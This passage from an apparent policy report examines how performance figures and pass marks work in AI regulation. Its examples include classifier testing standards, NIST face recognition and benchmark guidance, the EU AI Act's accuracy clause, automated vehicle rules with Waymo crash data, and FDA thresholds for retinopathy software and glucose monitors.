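| Tool B | 9 | 100 | 89.9% | 90% | 89.9% |

Accuracy ranks the three in exactly the wrong order for anyone who mainly wants to find cancers. B finds three more cancers than A but sends 80 more healthy people for needless check-ups, so it is better only if missing a cancer is more than 80/3, or about 27, times as bad as a needless check-up. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss such a weighting factor, and warn that some people reject any trade-off between a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service. Accuracy counts both errors as equally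 bad, so a committee that told every maker to report it would in effect be setting the factor at 1, perhaps without noticing.

### What ISO/IEC TS 4213 asks for

ISO/IEC TS 4213 is the international specification for testing classifiers, which are models that sort items into groups. India adopted the 2022 text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023). It contains few strict requirements:

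- Testers who compare models must use the same test data for all of them.
- No test sample may overlap with the training data, and developers may not use the test data to tune the model.
- Testers may not change the hardware or software during the test.
- Anyone who makes a claim about performance must account for the number and distribution of the test samples.

The second rule matters because a model can score well for the wrong reason. If a maker has three photographs of the same patient and puts two in the training data and one in the test data, the model may recognise the patient's skin instead of the disease. The specification gives a similar example with recordings of Spanish speakers, and its solution is to keep each person's data in only one of the two sets.

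The specification defines how to compute accuracy, sensitivity (which it calls recall), specificity and many other metrics. It recommends against comparing models by accuracy unless the groups are of roughly similar size. It also suggests a comparison with a trivial baseline, such as a program that always picks the most common group. In an example in its annex, a model sorts 4,964 items into groups A, B and C and gets 85.9% right overall, but only 29% of those in C. A program that always answered "B" would get 86.7% right, because 4,305 of the items belong to B.

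The disclosure list is sensible too. It includes the source, size and composition of the training and test data, how the testers established the right answers, and the numbers of true and false positives at representative settings. But every item is only a recommendation. A maker could leave out most of the list, choose its own metric and still follow the specification, which sets no score for a model to reach.

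A full international standard, ISO's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, will replace this text. It extends the methods to models that predict quantities, group similar items or make recommendations. ISO sent it to its members in mid-2026, and DIN still lists it as a draft.

### Face recognition, tested blind

A standard can set detailed rules for measurement without setting a pass mark, as in biometric testing. A face recognition program compares two photographs, gives them a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. It can match two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false non-match). Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so a maker could bring either rate close to zero and advertise only that one. ISO/IEC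 19795-1, the first part of the international series on biometric performance testing, therefore defines both rates and sets rules for how testers collect data, run the test and report the results.

It also covers people a system can't process at all. Suppose a fingerprint reader fails to capture 5% of fingers, perhaps because manual work has worn them smooth, and wrongly rejects 1% of the rest. The maker might advertise only the 1%, but the overall rate of false rejection is 5% + (95% × 1%), or about 6%.

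The best-known tests of this type come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Developers send NIST their face recognition software, and NIST runs it on visa photographs, mug shots and other images that the developers have never seen. NIST then sets each program's threshold so that they all produce false matches at the same rate, for instance one per million comparisons of different people, and publishes the share of true matches that each program misses. NIST uses that rate to compare the programs, not as a pass mark, so a program that misses half of its true matches still appears in the results.

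Buyers can learn things from these results that makers have little reason to advertise. In a 2019 NIST report, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some demographic groups as for others. A common test can also track progress. NIST reported in 2018 that searches of a large database failed about 0.2% of the time with the best software, down from 4% in 2014. It credited advances in neural networks, and the figures don't show that publishing the results caused the improvement.

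NIST is now trying blind tests on other AI. Its new AITE programme will start with large models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*.

### No failures in how many trials?

An error rate means little without the size of the test, and this is easiest to see when a tool makes no errors at all. As with the clean safety records of AI developers, if the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

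(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A maker that reports no failures in 30 trials has shown only that the failure rate is probably below 10%. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the bound is 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three: divide three by the number of trials. The rule slightly overstates the bound for small samples.

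The rule also explains why biometric tests have to be so large. To show that a program's false match rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million independent comparisons without a false match. Independence is hard to achieve. A set of 1,000 photographs of different people yields 499,500 pairs, but each photograph appears in 999 of them, so one unusual face can cause a cluster of errors. TS 4213 requires testers to account for the number and distribution of samples. Without that account, a reader can't tell how much evidence a result of zero errors provides.

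### One exam, two scores

Language models are harder to test than classifiers because testers have more choices to make, starting with how to word the question. In January 2026 NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and grades the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the test, and analyse and report the results.

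In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, built on that draft. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises testers to define the ability they want to measure before they start, and to state what the definition leaves out. They should document why a benchmark fits that definition and consider whether the model might have seen the questions in training. If software grades the answers, they should check a sample of its grades against human judgment. They should also record each change they make while refining the test, why they made it, and how it affected the results.

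The Network wants testers to score every model the same way, but it lets them adapt the wording of prompts to each model, because a prompt that suits one model can make another perform worse. Two careful testers can therefore both follow the guide and publish different scores for the same model. Adapting the prompts makes sense if the aim is to find out the most a model can do, but a company that wants to know what its staff will get from everyday use needs a different test.

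Different ways of measuring performance can produce very different scores. In a hypothetical case, a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. If a question counts as correct only when the model gets it right five times in a row, the score falls to 86%. A model with these scores would meet a buyer's 90% requirement under the first protocol but not the second.

Such a drop in the score also shows that at least some of the model's errors are intermittent. If a model always failed the same 3% of questions, its score would stay at 97% however many times each question was repeated. With an independent 3% chance of error on each try, it would get only 0.97⁵, or about 86%, of the questions right five times in a row. For a user who asks once and trusts the answer, intermittent errors may be worse than a fixed gap in the model's knowledge, because a successful trial run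 doesn't rule them out.

In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers told NIST about this kind of problem and presented their findings on the reliability of AI agents. In a separate NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use statistical models to estimate how difficult each question is and where the variation in scores comes from. These estimates help a reader judge whether one model's small lead over another is meaningful.

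NIST's other recent draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), if anything makes results less comparable. It gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own tests. A bank's own test will probably suit it better than a public benchmark would, but its results will not be comparable with those of other organisations.

### Article 15 and its missing standard

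The AI Act relies heavily on declared figures. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and it requires providers to declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, connect this declaration to two other duties. Providers must tell deployers, the organisations that use the system, what accuracy to expect, and their technical documentation for the authorities must cover accuracy for specific persons or groups. That documentation must also justify the choice of metrics.

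The Commission's request for standards defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task its makers designed it for, and distinguishes this from statistical accuracy. The program that flags nobody should therefore fail Article 15 despite its 99% statistical accuracy. The Act doesn't specify whether Tool A's 60% sensitivity is appropriate.

JTC 21 originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2. An early round of comments on that draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry from the Serbian standards body. By July the plan had changed. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's government, shows Part 2 as a standard on transparency and includes no part on accuracy. Separate projects on accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (Part 5) then began on 4 August 2026, according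 to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which lists no draft for either. DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract under that title is about transparency.

Part 4 will contain terminology, requirements and guidance on accuracy that are "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Such a general standard could require proper tests and full disclosure but is unlikely to set pass marks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, writing when Part 2 still covered accuracy, expected the standard to support procedures and leave providers to choose metrics and limits, and nothing about the new projects suggests otherwise.

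Robustness, the ability to keep performing when conditions change, is even harder to measure with one method. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares two studies of AI that detects disease in medical images. In the first, researchers attacked a kidney cancer model with manipulated images. In the second, researchers trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones as well.

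Both teams reported AUROC before and after the change. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. A model that withstands manipulated images may still fail in another country, so the provider has to declare both the metric and the kind of change the model withstood. Tamponi and colleagues want standards to list the relevant changes for each field, as part of a layered scheme similar to Bisconti and Galisai's.

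### What a hospital can do with the figures

The best argument for measurement standards is that they let people who know the setting choose the limit. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year. A tool that replaced those check-ups would have to outperform dermatologists, but one that only helped family doctors with other patients could be useful with a lower score. With comparable figures for each tool, the hospital could apply these limits itself, and a regulator could later turn them into pass marks without inventing a test. Like Bisconti and Galisai, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reject a uniform limit for all high-risk uses, but their example suggests that a limit for a single use is feasible.

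Figures can be compared only if they come from the same test, and Article 15 doesn't ensure that they do. The maker of Tool A could declare 97.6% accuracy and the maker of Tool B 90% sensitivity. Both figures would be true, but the hospital couldn't use them to rank the tools. Even if both makers used the same metric, one might have tested on easier images. The authorities can question these choices, but they may not look at the file until something has gone wrong.

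A tool that misses most melanomas still conforms to a measurement standard if its maker reports the miss rate correctly. The word "appropriate" in the Act is supposed to keep such a tool off the market, but an authority that wants to remove it has to argue its case without a pass mark to cite. Competition may help keep it out of use, since few hospitals would knowingly buy it. That is less reassuring for a job applicant or an asylum seeker, who doesn't choose the system that assesses them.

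Even honest and comparable performance figures describe results across a group, not for each person in it. Frohnapfel and colleagues show that models with similar overall accuracy can reach opposite decisions about the same person. They propose that providers train many comparable models and give deployers a "conflict ratio" for each case, which is the share of models that reach the minority decision. If 60 of 100 models would invite an applicant to an interview and 40 would reject her, the ratio is 0.4, and a human reviewer should look closely at her application.

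In one experiment with artificial data, 200 models were enough for a good approximation, so the method doesn't require a prohibitive amount of computation. However, the conflict ratio depends on which models count as comparable. The experiments included any model whose accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best model's, which was about 78%. That margin is generous, and some of the disagreement may come from worse models. A standard that adopted the conflict ratio would have to fix the margin, which is again partly a value judgment.

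An easier improvement would be to make providers publish the raw counts. If a hospital knows that a tool found 9 of 10 cancers and wrongly flagged 100 of 990 healthy people, it can calculate whichever metric it likes and decide how many needless check-ups it would accept to avoid missing one cancer. TS 4213 already recommends reporting such counts, and Part 4 could make this compulsory. If an independent body also kept the test images secret, as NIST does with face images, providers would find it much harder to produce flattering figures, and none of this would require agreement on a pass mark.

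## How do numerical requirements work for automated vehicles?

Regulators of automated vehicles go further than a measurement standard because they set some pass marks. The clearest examples are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer, accelerate and brake on motorways while the driver does something else, but the driver must be able to take over when asked. The first version of the regulation, which took effect in January 2021, capped their speed at 60 km/h, and the current version allows up to 130 km/h.

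The regulation works through type approval. A carmaker submits one representative vehicle and a file of documents to a national authority, whose approval then covers every vehicle of the same type.

### A car cuts in

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car doing 40 km/h pulls into its lane just ahead. The closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s. Dividing the gap between the cars by the closing speed gives the time to collision, which is how long they have before they touch if neither changes speed. The regulation measures it when the other car's front tyre is 30 cm past the lane marking. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is then more than

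*v* ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term comes from the physics of braking. A car that brakes at 6 m/s², which is hard, uses up *v*²/(2 × 6) metres of the gap before it stops closing in, and dividing that distance by *v* turns it into a time. The 0.35 s presumably covers the delay before the brakes reach full force. At 20 km/h the limit is

5.56 ÷ 12 + 0.35 = 0.46 + 0.35 ≈ 0.81 s

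In that time the gap shrinks by 4.5 m. The system must therefore avoid hitting a car that leaves a 5 m gap, but a crash with one that leaves only 4 m doesn't breach this clause. The clause applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles, such as driverless taxis and shuttles, and has a similar formula for cut-ins. It allows slightly less time for the brakes to respond, so these vehicles have to cope with later cut-ins. Vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers get much more time, because the formula assumes that they brake at only 2.4 m/s², as harder braking could throw people to the floor.

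| Closing speed | UN Regulation No. 157 | EU regulation, belted passengers | EU regulation, standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 0.71 s | 1.32 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.28 s | 1.18 s | 2.47 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.74 s | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

The UN regulation also has a general clause against causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To help decide which collisions are preventable, an annex describes a competent and careful simulated driver. This driver ignores another car until it strays more than 37.5 cm from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 s to recognise the risk, another 0.75 s to start braking and 0.6 s to reach full braking force. At a closing speed of 20 km/h, the gap shrinks by 6.4 m before braking starts. A second model assumes a driver who anticipates trouble and brakes gently at first. Both models are guidance, and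 software for the second is public.

The formula and the simulated driver sometimes set different standards. At 20 km/h, the first model's careful driver needs about 1.8 s after noticing the drift to avoid a crash. In the hardest case the formula covers, the system has only 0.72 + 0.81 = 1.53 s, assuming the drift becomes noticeable at the start of the 0.72 s, so it has to do better than the simulated driver. If the other car drifts across slowly, the simulated driver has more time and might avoid a crash that the formula would excuse, although the general clause could still apply.

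The approval authority chooses the speeds and distances for the track tests and must include cut-ins that no car could handle. The pass mark applies to every combination of conditions in which the system is designed to work, so a carmaker can't pass just by tuning the car for one published test.

Regulation No. 157 also includes design and process requirements. The car's design must include a recorder that shows whether the system or the driver was in control. Auditors check that the carmaker has a working safety management system and examine its analysis of selected hazards. These audits resemble the process standards for AI, but a carmaker with excellent documentation still fails if its car hits the target in the track test.

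### One death in ten million hours

For overall safety, which a formula for cut-ins doesn't measure, the EU regulation suggests a target of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. The Commission derived this target from EU accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars.

The figure appears in a footnote as an indicative value. The manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria and must show the approval authority that its vehicle is no more dangerous than human-driven vehicles in a comparable service. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona et al., 2024), a guide from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls the figure "merely one example". The maker of a driverless taxi could compare its vehicle with ordinary taxis, and could count deaths per kilometre or per trip instead of per hour.

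An hourly target allows slower vehicles more deaths per kilometre. In ten million hours, a shuttle averaging 20 km/h covers 200 million km and a truck averaging 80 km/h covers 800 million. If both exactly meet the target, the shuttle causes four times as many deaths per kilometre.

Nobody can observe a rate as low as 10⁻⁷ on a test track, so the guide describes three indirect methods. A manufacturer can simulate many traffic situations and weight the results by how often each occurs. It can run the new software on recordings of real trips and estimate how many crashes there would have been. Or it can break a rare failure down into more common ones and measure how often those occur on the road.

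The third method shows how much such evidence depends on its assumptions. Suppose a vehicle hits a pedestrian only if its camera and its radar both miss her, and each misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000. If the two fail independently, both miss 1 in 100 million. But if 1% of the camera's misses happen in weather that also makes the radar miss her, both miss about 1 in a million, or 100 times as many. The guide therefore requires anyone using the method to show that the failures are independent to a certain degree.

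The authority then spot-checks the argument and has the vehicle tested on a track and in real traffic. The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its safety management system, valid for at most three years, and must report on the vehicles' performance every year after approval.

The baseline is also a problem because accident data cover all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that people involved in fatal crashes don't represent the average careful driver. A vehicle could therefore match the average and still drive worse than a careful person. Regulation No. 157 avoids this by defining an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a competently and carefully driven car. The EU regulation compares the vehicle only with "a manually driven vehicle", though manufacturers must take data on careful drivers into account where they exist.

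### As safe as a careful driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses the careful driver as its benchmark, but sets no numerical threshold. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

Under British traffic law, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply that test to one driver after one incident, with the help of witnesses. Officials who approve software for automated vehicles have to apply it in advance to millions of journeys, so they will need something measurable and may use reaction times like those in the UN's model.

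UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets no numerical limit on overall risk either. The developer must write a safety case, a structured argument of the kind some AI companies have begun to produce, that covers a long list of topics. This approach suits a standard for very different machines, since the same crash limit could hardly work for both a delivery robot and a 40-tonne truck.

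The United Nations has taken a similar approach for fully driverless vehicles. Its vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require a safety case and a safety management system, and they come in two texts. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the one for type approval as No. 185 and notes that it covers everything from light four-wheelers to buses and trucks. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries without type approval, such as the United States, can also use.

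Neither text seems to rely on a headline number like the EU's. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, reports that the January draft of the Global Technical Regulation emphasised the safety case instead of prescribing a single performance metric. The draft's central principle was that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

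The UN could write an exact formula for lane keeping because motorway traffic produces only a few kinds of emergency. City streets produce far more, so a safety case is a reasonable choice there. But two national authorities could accept very different evidence for the same claim. UN experts have been drafting guidance to prevent this. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that they expected to refine it for a meeting in September 2026. That guidance may matter more in practice than the regulation's general principle.

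### How many miles are enough?

The obvious way to compare a machine with human drivers is to put it on the road and count. Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, worked out how long that would take. American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet has to drive about

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

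without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

Even then, the evidence would only show that the fleet is no worse than the average driver. Showing that it is better takes far longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. It argues that this and similar estimates use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes another method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

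The EU's indicative target is harder to demonstrate than the American average. The target is one death per ten million hours, which at 25 mph is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate it. In June 2024 the EU still limited a series of fully automated vehicles to 1,500, according to *EU 2022/1426 & interpretation document and transition to large series* (2024), a presentation by DG GROW, the Commission's industry department. If 1,500 vehicles each drove ten hours a day, they would need about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours. The manufacturer would probably have replaced the software many times by then, and it isn't obvious that miles driven with an old version count as evidence for a new one.

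Critics have found fault with both RAND's counting and its logic. Driverless Future, a blog on automated vehicles, points out that RAND counted deaths rather than fatal crashes, and one crash can kill several people. In the figures the blog cites, 32,166 fatal crashes caused 35,091 deaths. Counting crashes lowers the rate for human drivers by about 8% and raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 300 million.

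The other, more fundamental objection comes from *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers. The researcher who wrote it argues that nobody puts a car on the road without good reasons to think it is safe, so the useful question is how much the miles add to the confidence engineers already have from design work and earlier tests. This approach is more realistic and could reduce the mileage needed, but the answer depends on how far the authority trusts the earlier evidence.

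Injuries are much easier to study than deaths because they are more common. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so automated vehicles could show a rate no higher than that by driving about 4 million miles without an injury.

### What an average can hide

Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, has driven far enough to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

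This is strong evidence. In an earlier analysis of 7.1 million miles, Waymo found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.8 for human drivers. If the human rate were still 2.8, human drivers would have had about 760 injury crashes over 270 million miles and Waymo about 140. That gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance, though some of it could come from the choice of comparison, because Waymo decided which human drivers were comparable and people don't report all their minor crashes.

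There is much less evidence on deaths. At the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over 270 million miles. With so few, one more or one fewer changes the rate a lot, so it would be a mistake to apply the 82% figure to deaths.

It is also unclear how Waymo compares with a careful driver. Its cars crash at 18% of the rate of comparable human drivers. If careful drivers crash at a third of that human rate, Waymo's cars crash about half as often as they do, but if careful drivers crash at a tenth of it, Waymo's cars crash more often.

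In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

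If Waymo is right that there were no collisions, these failures don't add to a count of injury crashes, but a car that drove into a closed work zone may have been lucky that no workers were in its path. It is also worrying that several cars made the same mistake. Human drivers each have their own habits and attention, but a whole fleet can share one software fault.

An average can also hide one type of road behind another. The following figures are invented:

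| | Miles driven | Injury crashes, human drivers | Injury crashes, automated cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 90 million | 270 | 45 |
| Freeways | 10 million | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 100 million | 275 | 55 |

The automated cars have 80% fewer injury crashes overall but twice as many on freeways. A regulator who saw only the totals would have no reason to restrict them on freeways. The freeway figures are small enough for chance to play a part, which is a reason to gather more data from freeways, rather than from city driving, before expanding there.

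California's ban and Waymo's 82% are therefore compatible. A car can be much safer than human drivers on most trips and still not be ready for one kind of road. The EU regulation addresses this by requiring manufacturers to show that their system doesn't increase risk, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. Safety in every scenario is much harder to prove with road data because each scenario accounts for only a small share of the miles, so manufacturers will have to rely mostly on simulation and track tests.

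### Why driving suits numbers

Regulators can set numerical requirements for driving partly because the task is well defined. A manufacturer has to state the conditions in which its system works, such as on motorways in dry weather, and the system must recognise when it is leaving them. People largely agree on what counts as a failure within those conditions.

Regulators can also compare automated vehicles with human drivers, without first deciding how many deaths are acceptable. People already drive trillions of miles a year, and police, hospitals and insurers have recorded crashes for decades, for reasons unrelated to AI. These records are imperfect, especially for minor crashes, but the EU's fatality figure and Waymo's comparison would be impossible without them.

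Vehicle rules state requirements in words instead of numbers where there is no suitable formula or no data on human drivers. The EU regulation, for example, requires vehicles to "respond appropriately" to road works and police officers, but it gives no formula for either. Waymo's cars handled both badly in California. Road closures vary too much for one equation to cover, and hardly anyone records how often human drivers enter one without hitting anything.

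## How do numerical requirements work for medical AI?

Medical regulators also use pass marks, but a pass mark can apply to one product's trial without appearing in any rule. A well-documented example is IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices can go on sale, authorised IDx-DR to give a result without a doctor reading the images. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA had allowed to do this.

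### 900 patients and an answer key from Wisconsin

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. IDx, which made the software, paid for the trial. To keep IDx from tuning the product to the test, an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and held the results until the end.

The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care clinics. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and took two pictures of each eye. IDx-DR then reported whether the patient had more than mild retinopathy. At the same visit, a professional photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of the retina. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded these without seeing IDx-DR's output, and their majority verdict counted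 as the right answer.

For 819 people, the trial had both a verdict and a result from the software.

| | Sensitivity (share of cases found) | Specificity (share of others left unflagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor that the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Pass mark | 85% | 82.5% |
| Raw result | 173 of 198, or 87.4% | 556 of 621, or 89.5% |
| Result after statistical adjustment | 87.2% | 90.7% |
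| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The adjustment to specificity was necessary because the trial had sought out people with poorly controlled diabetes, to be sure of enough cases.

The trial is good evidence that IDx-DR finds more than 75% of cases, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so a true rate of 83% remains possible. Formally, success required only that each floor be below its confidence interval. A system that found about 162 of the 198 cases, or 82%, would also have met that requirement for sensitivity. IDx-DR would have had to find about 180 for the lower end of the interval to reach 85%.

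Some participants had no completed expert grading. Counting these participants against the software, as a worst case, lowered its sensitivity to 80.7%, below the pass mark but above the floor.

### Who chose 85%?

IDx and the FDA discussed the performance thresholds before the trial. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, attributes them to "anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements".

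If a company expects its product to find 85% of cases and must show that the true rate is above 75%, a standard calculation gives a sample of 149 people with the disease. If it expects only 80%, it needs about 640, because a smaller gap between the expected rate and 75% is harder to distinguish from chance. So the 85% figure partly reflects how many patients the trial could recruit.

In a later paper, *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) give different FDA thresholds, 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. They say these came from an FDA-led Delphi process, in which experts answer questions over several rounds. Subtracting the paper's margins of 5 points for sensitivity and 2.5 for specificity gives floors of 75% and 77.5%, the same as in 2018, so the floors were probably the real requirement, whichever thresholds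 were official.

Neither account derives its numbers from how many people would lose their sight, but FDA's decision explains why the agency could tolerate some errors. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so the next screening offers another chance to catch a missed case. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway. Doctors also miss many cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes found between 33% and 73% of cases.

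### The rule leaves the marks out

When FDA authorises a new type of device, it can attach special controls, which are requirements for every later device of that type. The controls for retinal diagnostic software, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, require makers to measure sensitivity and specificity under realistic conditions and report confidence intervals, but they set no minimum for either measure. Makers must also analyse hazards, train users and publish a summary of the results on the label.

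This resembles a measurement standard, except that honestly reporting a bad result isn't enough to let a maker sell the product. FDA still has to decide whether a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The thresholds can differ between applications. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* shows that a rival to IDx-DR, cleared in 2022, had to exceed 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity. It scored 93.0% and 91.4% in a study of 531 people. *With an eye to AI and autonomous diagnosis*, an editorial on the IDx-DR trial, had predicted a higher bar for later systems, but only the specificity threshold was higher than IDx-DR's.

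The rule covers software for any retinal disease, so it makes sense to leave out the numbers, but this makes the requirement hard for newcomers to find. Medicine Iowa, a University of Iowa publication, mentions years of discussions between IDx and FDA, which a small company may struggle to afford. The numbers have also been mistaken for legal requirements. *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a study of a phone-based system, calls 85% and 82.5% "mandated" by FDA.

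A fixed 85% requirement could also have excluded a useful product. In the 2024 trial, a version of the software for a cheaper handheld camera found 81.5% of patients with the disease. Many clinics can't afford the larger camera, so the handheld version could reach more people. Abràmoff and colleagues calculate that it would find as many cases as the original if it reached about 7% more. This argument is reasonable but leaves out false alarms. The handheld version flagged 17.8% of people without the disease, nearly twice the original's 9.3%.

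The same trial shows that a sensitivity figure means little unless we know which expert grading the software was compared with. Measured per eye, the handheld version's sensitivity was 97.3% when experts graded the same handheld pictures that the software used. It was 79.6% when they graded wide stereoscopic pictures and scans, which showed disease outside the handheld camera's view. If a rule had required 85% without specifying which images the experts should grade, the maker could have passed or failed depending on the images it chose.

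### Numbers for glucose monitors

FDA's rule *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets numerical limits for continuous glucose monitors that work with other devices, often called interoperable monitors. These sensors measure sugar under the skin every few minutes and can send their readings to an insulin pump. The rule requires makers to compare the readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time.

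| Monitor's reading | Share of readings that must be close | Share that must be roughly right |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Over 85% within 15 mg/dL | Over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Over 70% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Over 80% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |

Across the whole range, over 87% of readings must also be within 20% of the laboratory value. Some errors must never occur in the study, such as the monitor showing less than 70 when the true value is above 180.

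Each percentage applies to the bottom of a one-sided 95% confidence range, so a lucky result from a small study isn't enough. Suppose 87% of 1,000 low readings are within 15 mg/dL. If the readings are independent, the lower bound is

0.87 − 1.645 × √(0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.853

and the monitor meets the 85% limit. With 200 readings the bound drops to about 83%, and it fails. IDx-DR would have failed an 85% limit of this type too, since its lower bound was about 83.5%.

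These limits are possible for two reasons. First, readings can be compared with a reference measurement. The rule requires a laboratory method traceable to a higher-order reference, such as an internationally recognised material, so the right answer doesn't depend on an expert's opinion. Second, doctors know what an error can do to a patient. If a monitor shows 200 when the true value is 80, the patient or a pump may deliver unneeded insulin, and blood sugar can fall dangerously low. Numerical limits are also especially useful here because pump makers have to be able to rely on other companies' sensors.

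For retinopathy, the reference standard is a panel's judgment, and the harm from a missed case depends partly on when the patient comes back. This makes a numerical requirement harder to justify, though still possible for software that looks only for this disease and has a specified reference standard. Even the glucose rule uses words instead of numbers where FDA had less information. It requires accuracy in children to be "similar" to accuracy in adults, and FDA decides whether it is.

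### What the process standards add

Device makers also have to follow process requirements. ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices, covers areas such as design reviews, suppliers, complaints and corrective action. It became part of US law on 2 February 2026, when FDA replaced most of its own quality rules with a reference to the 2016 edition. IEC 62304, which covers the life cycle of medical software, requires the maker to write down what the software must do, test it against those requirements, control versions and deal with reported bugs. It requires more work for software whose failure could cause more harm. ISO 14971, on risk management, supplies the hazard analysis for both.

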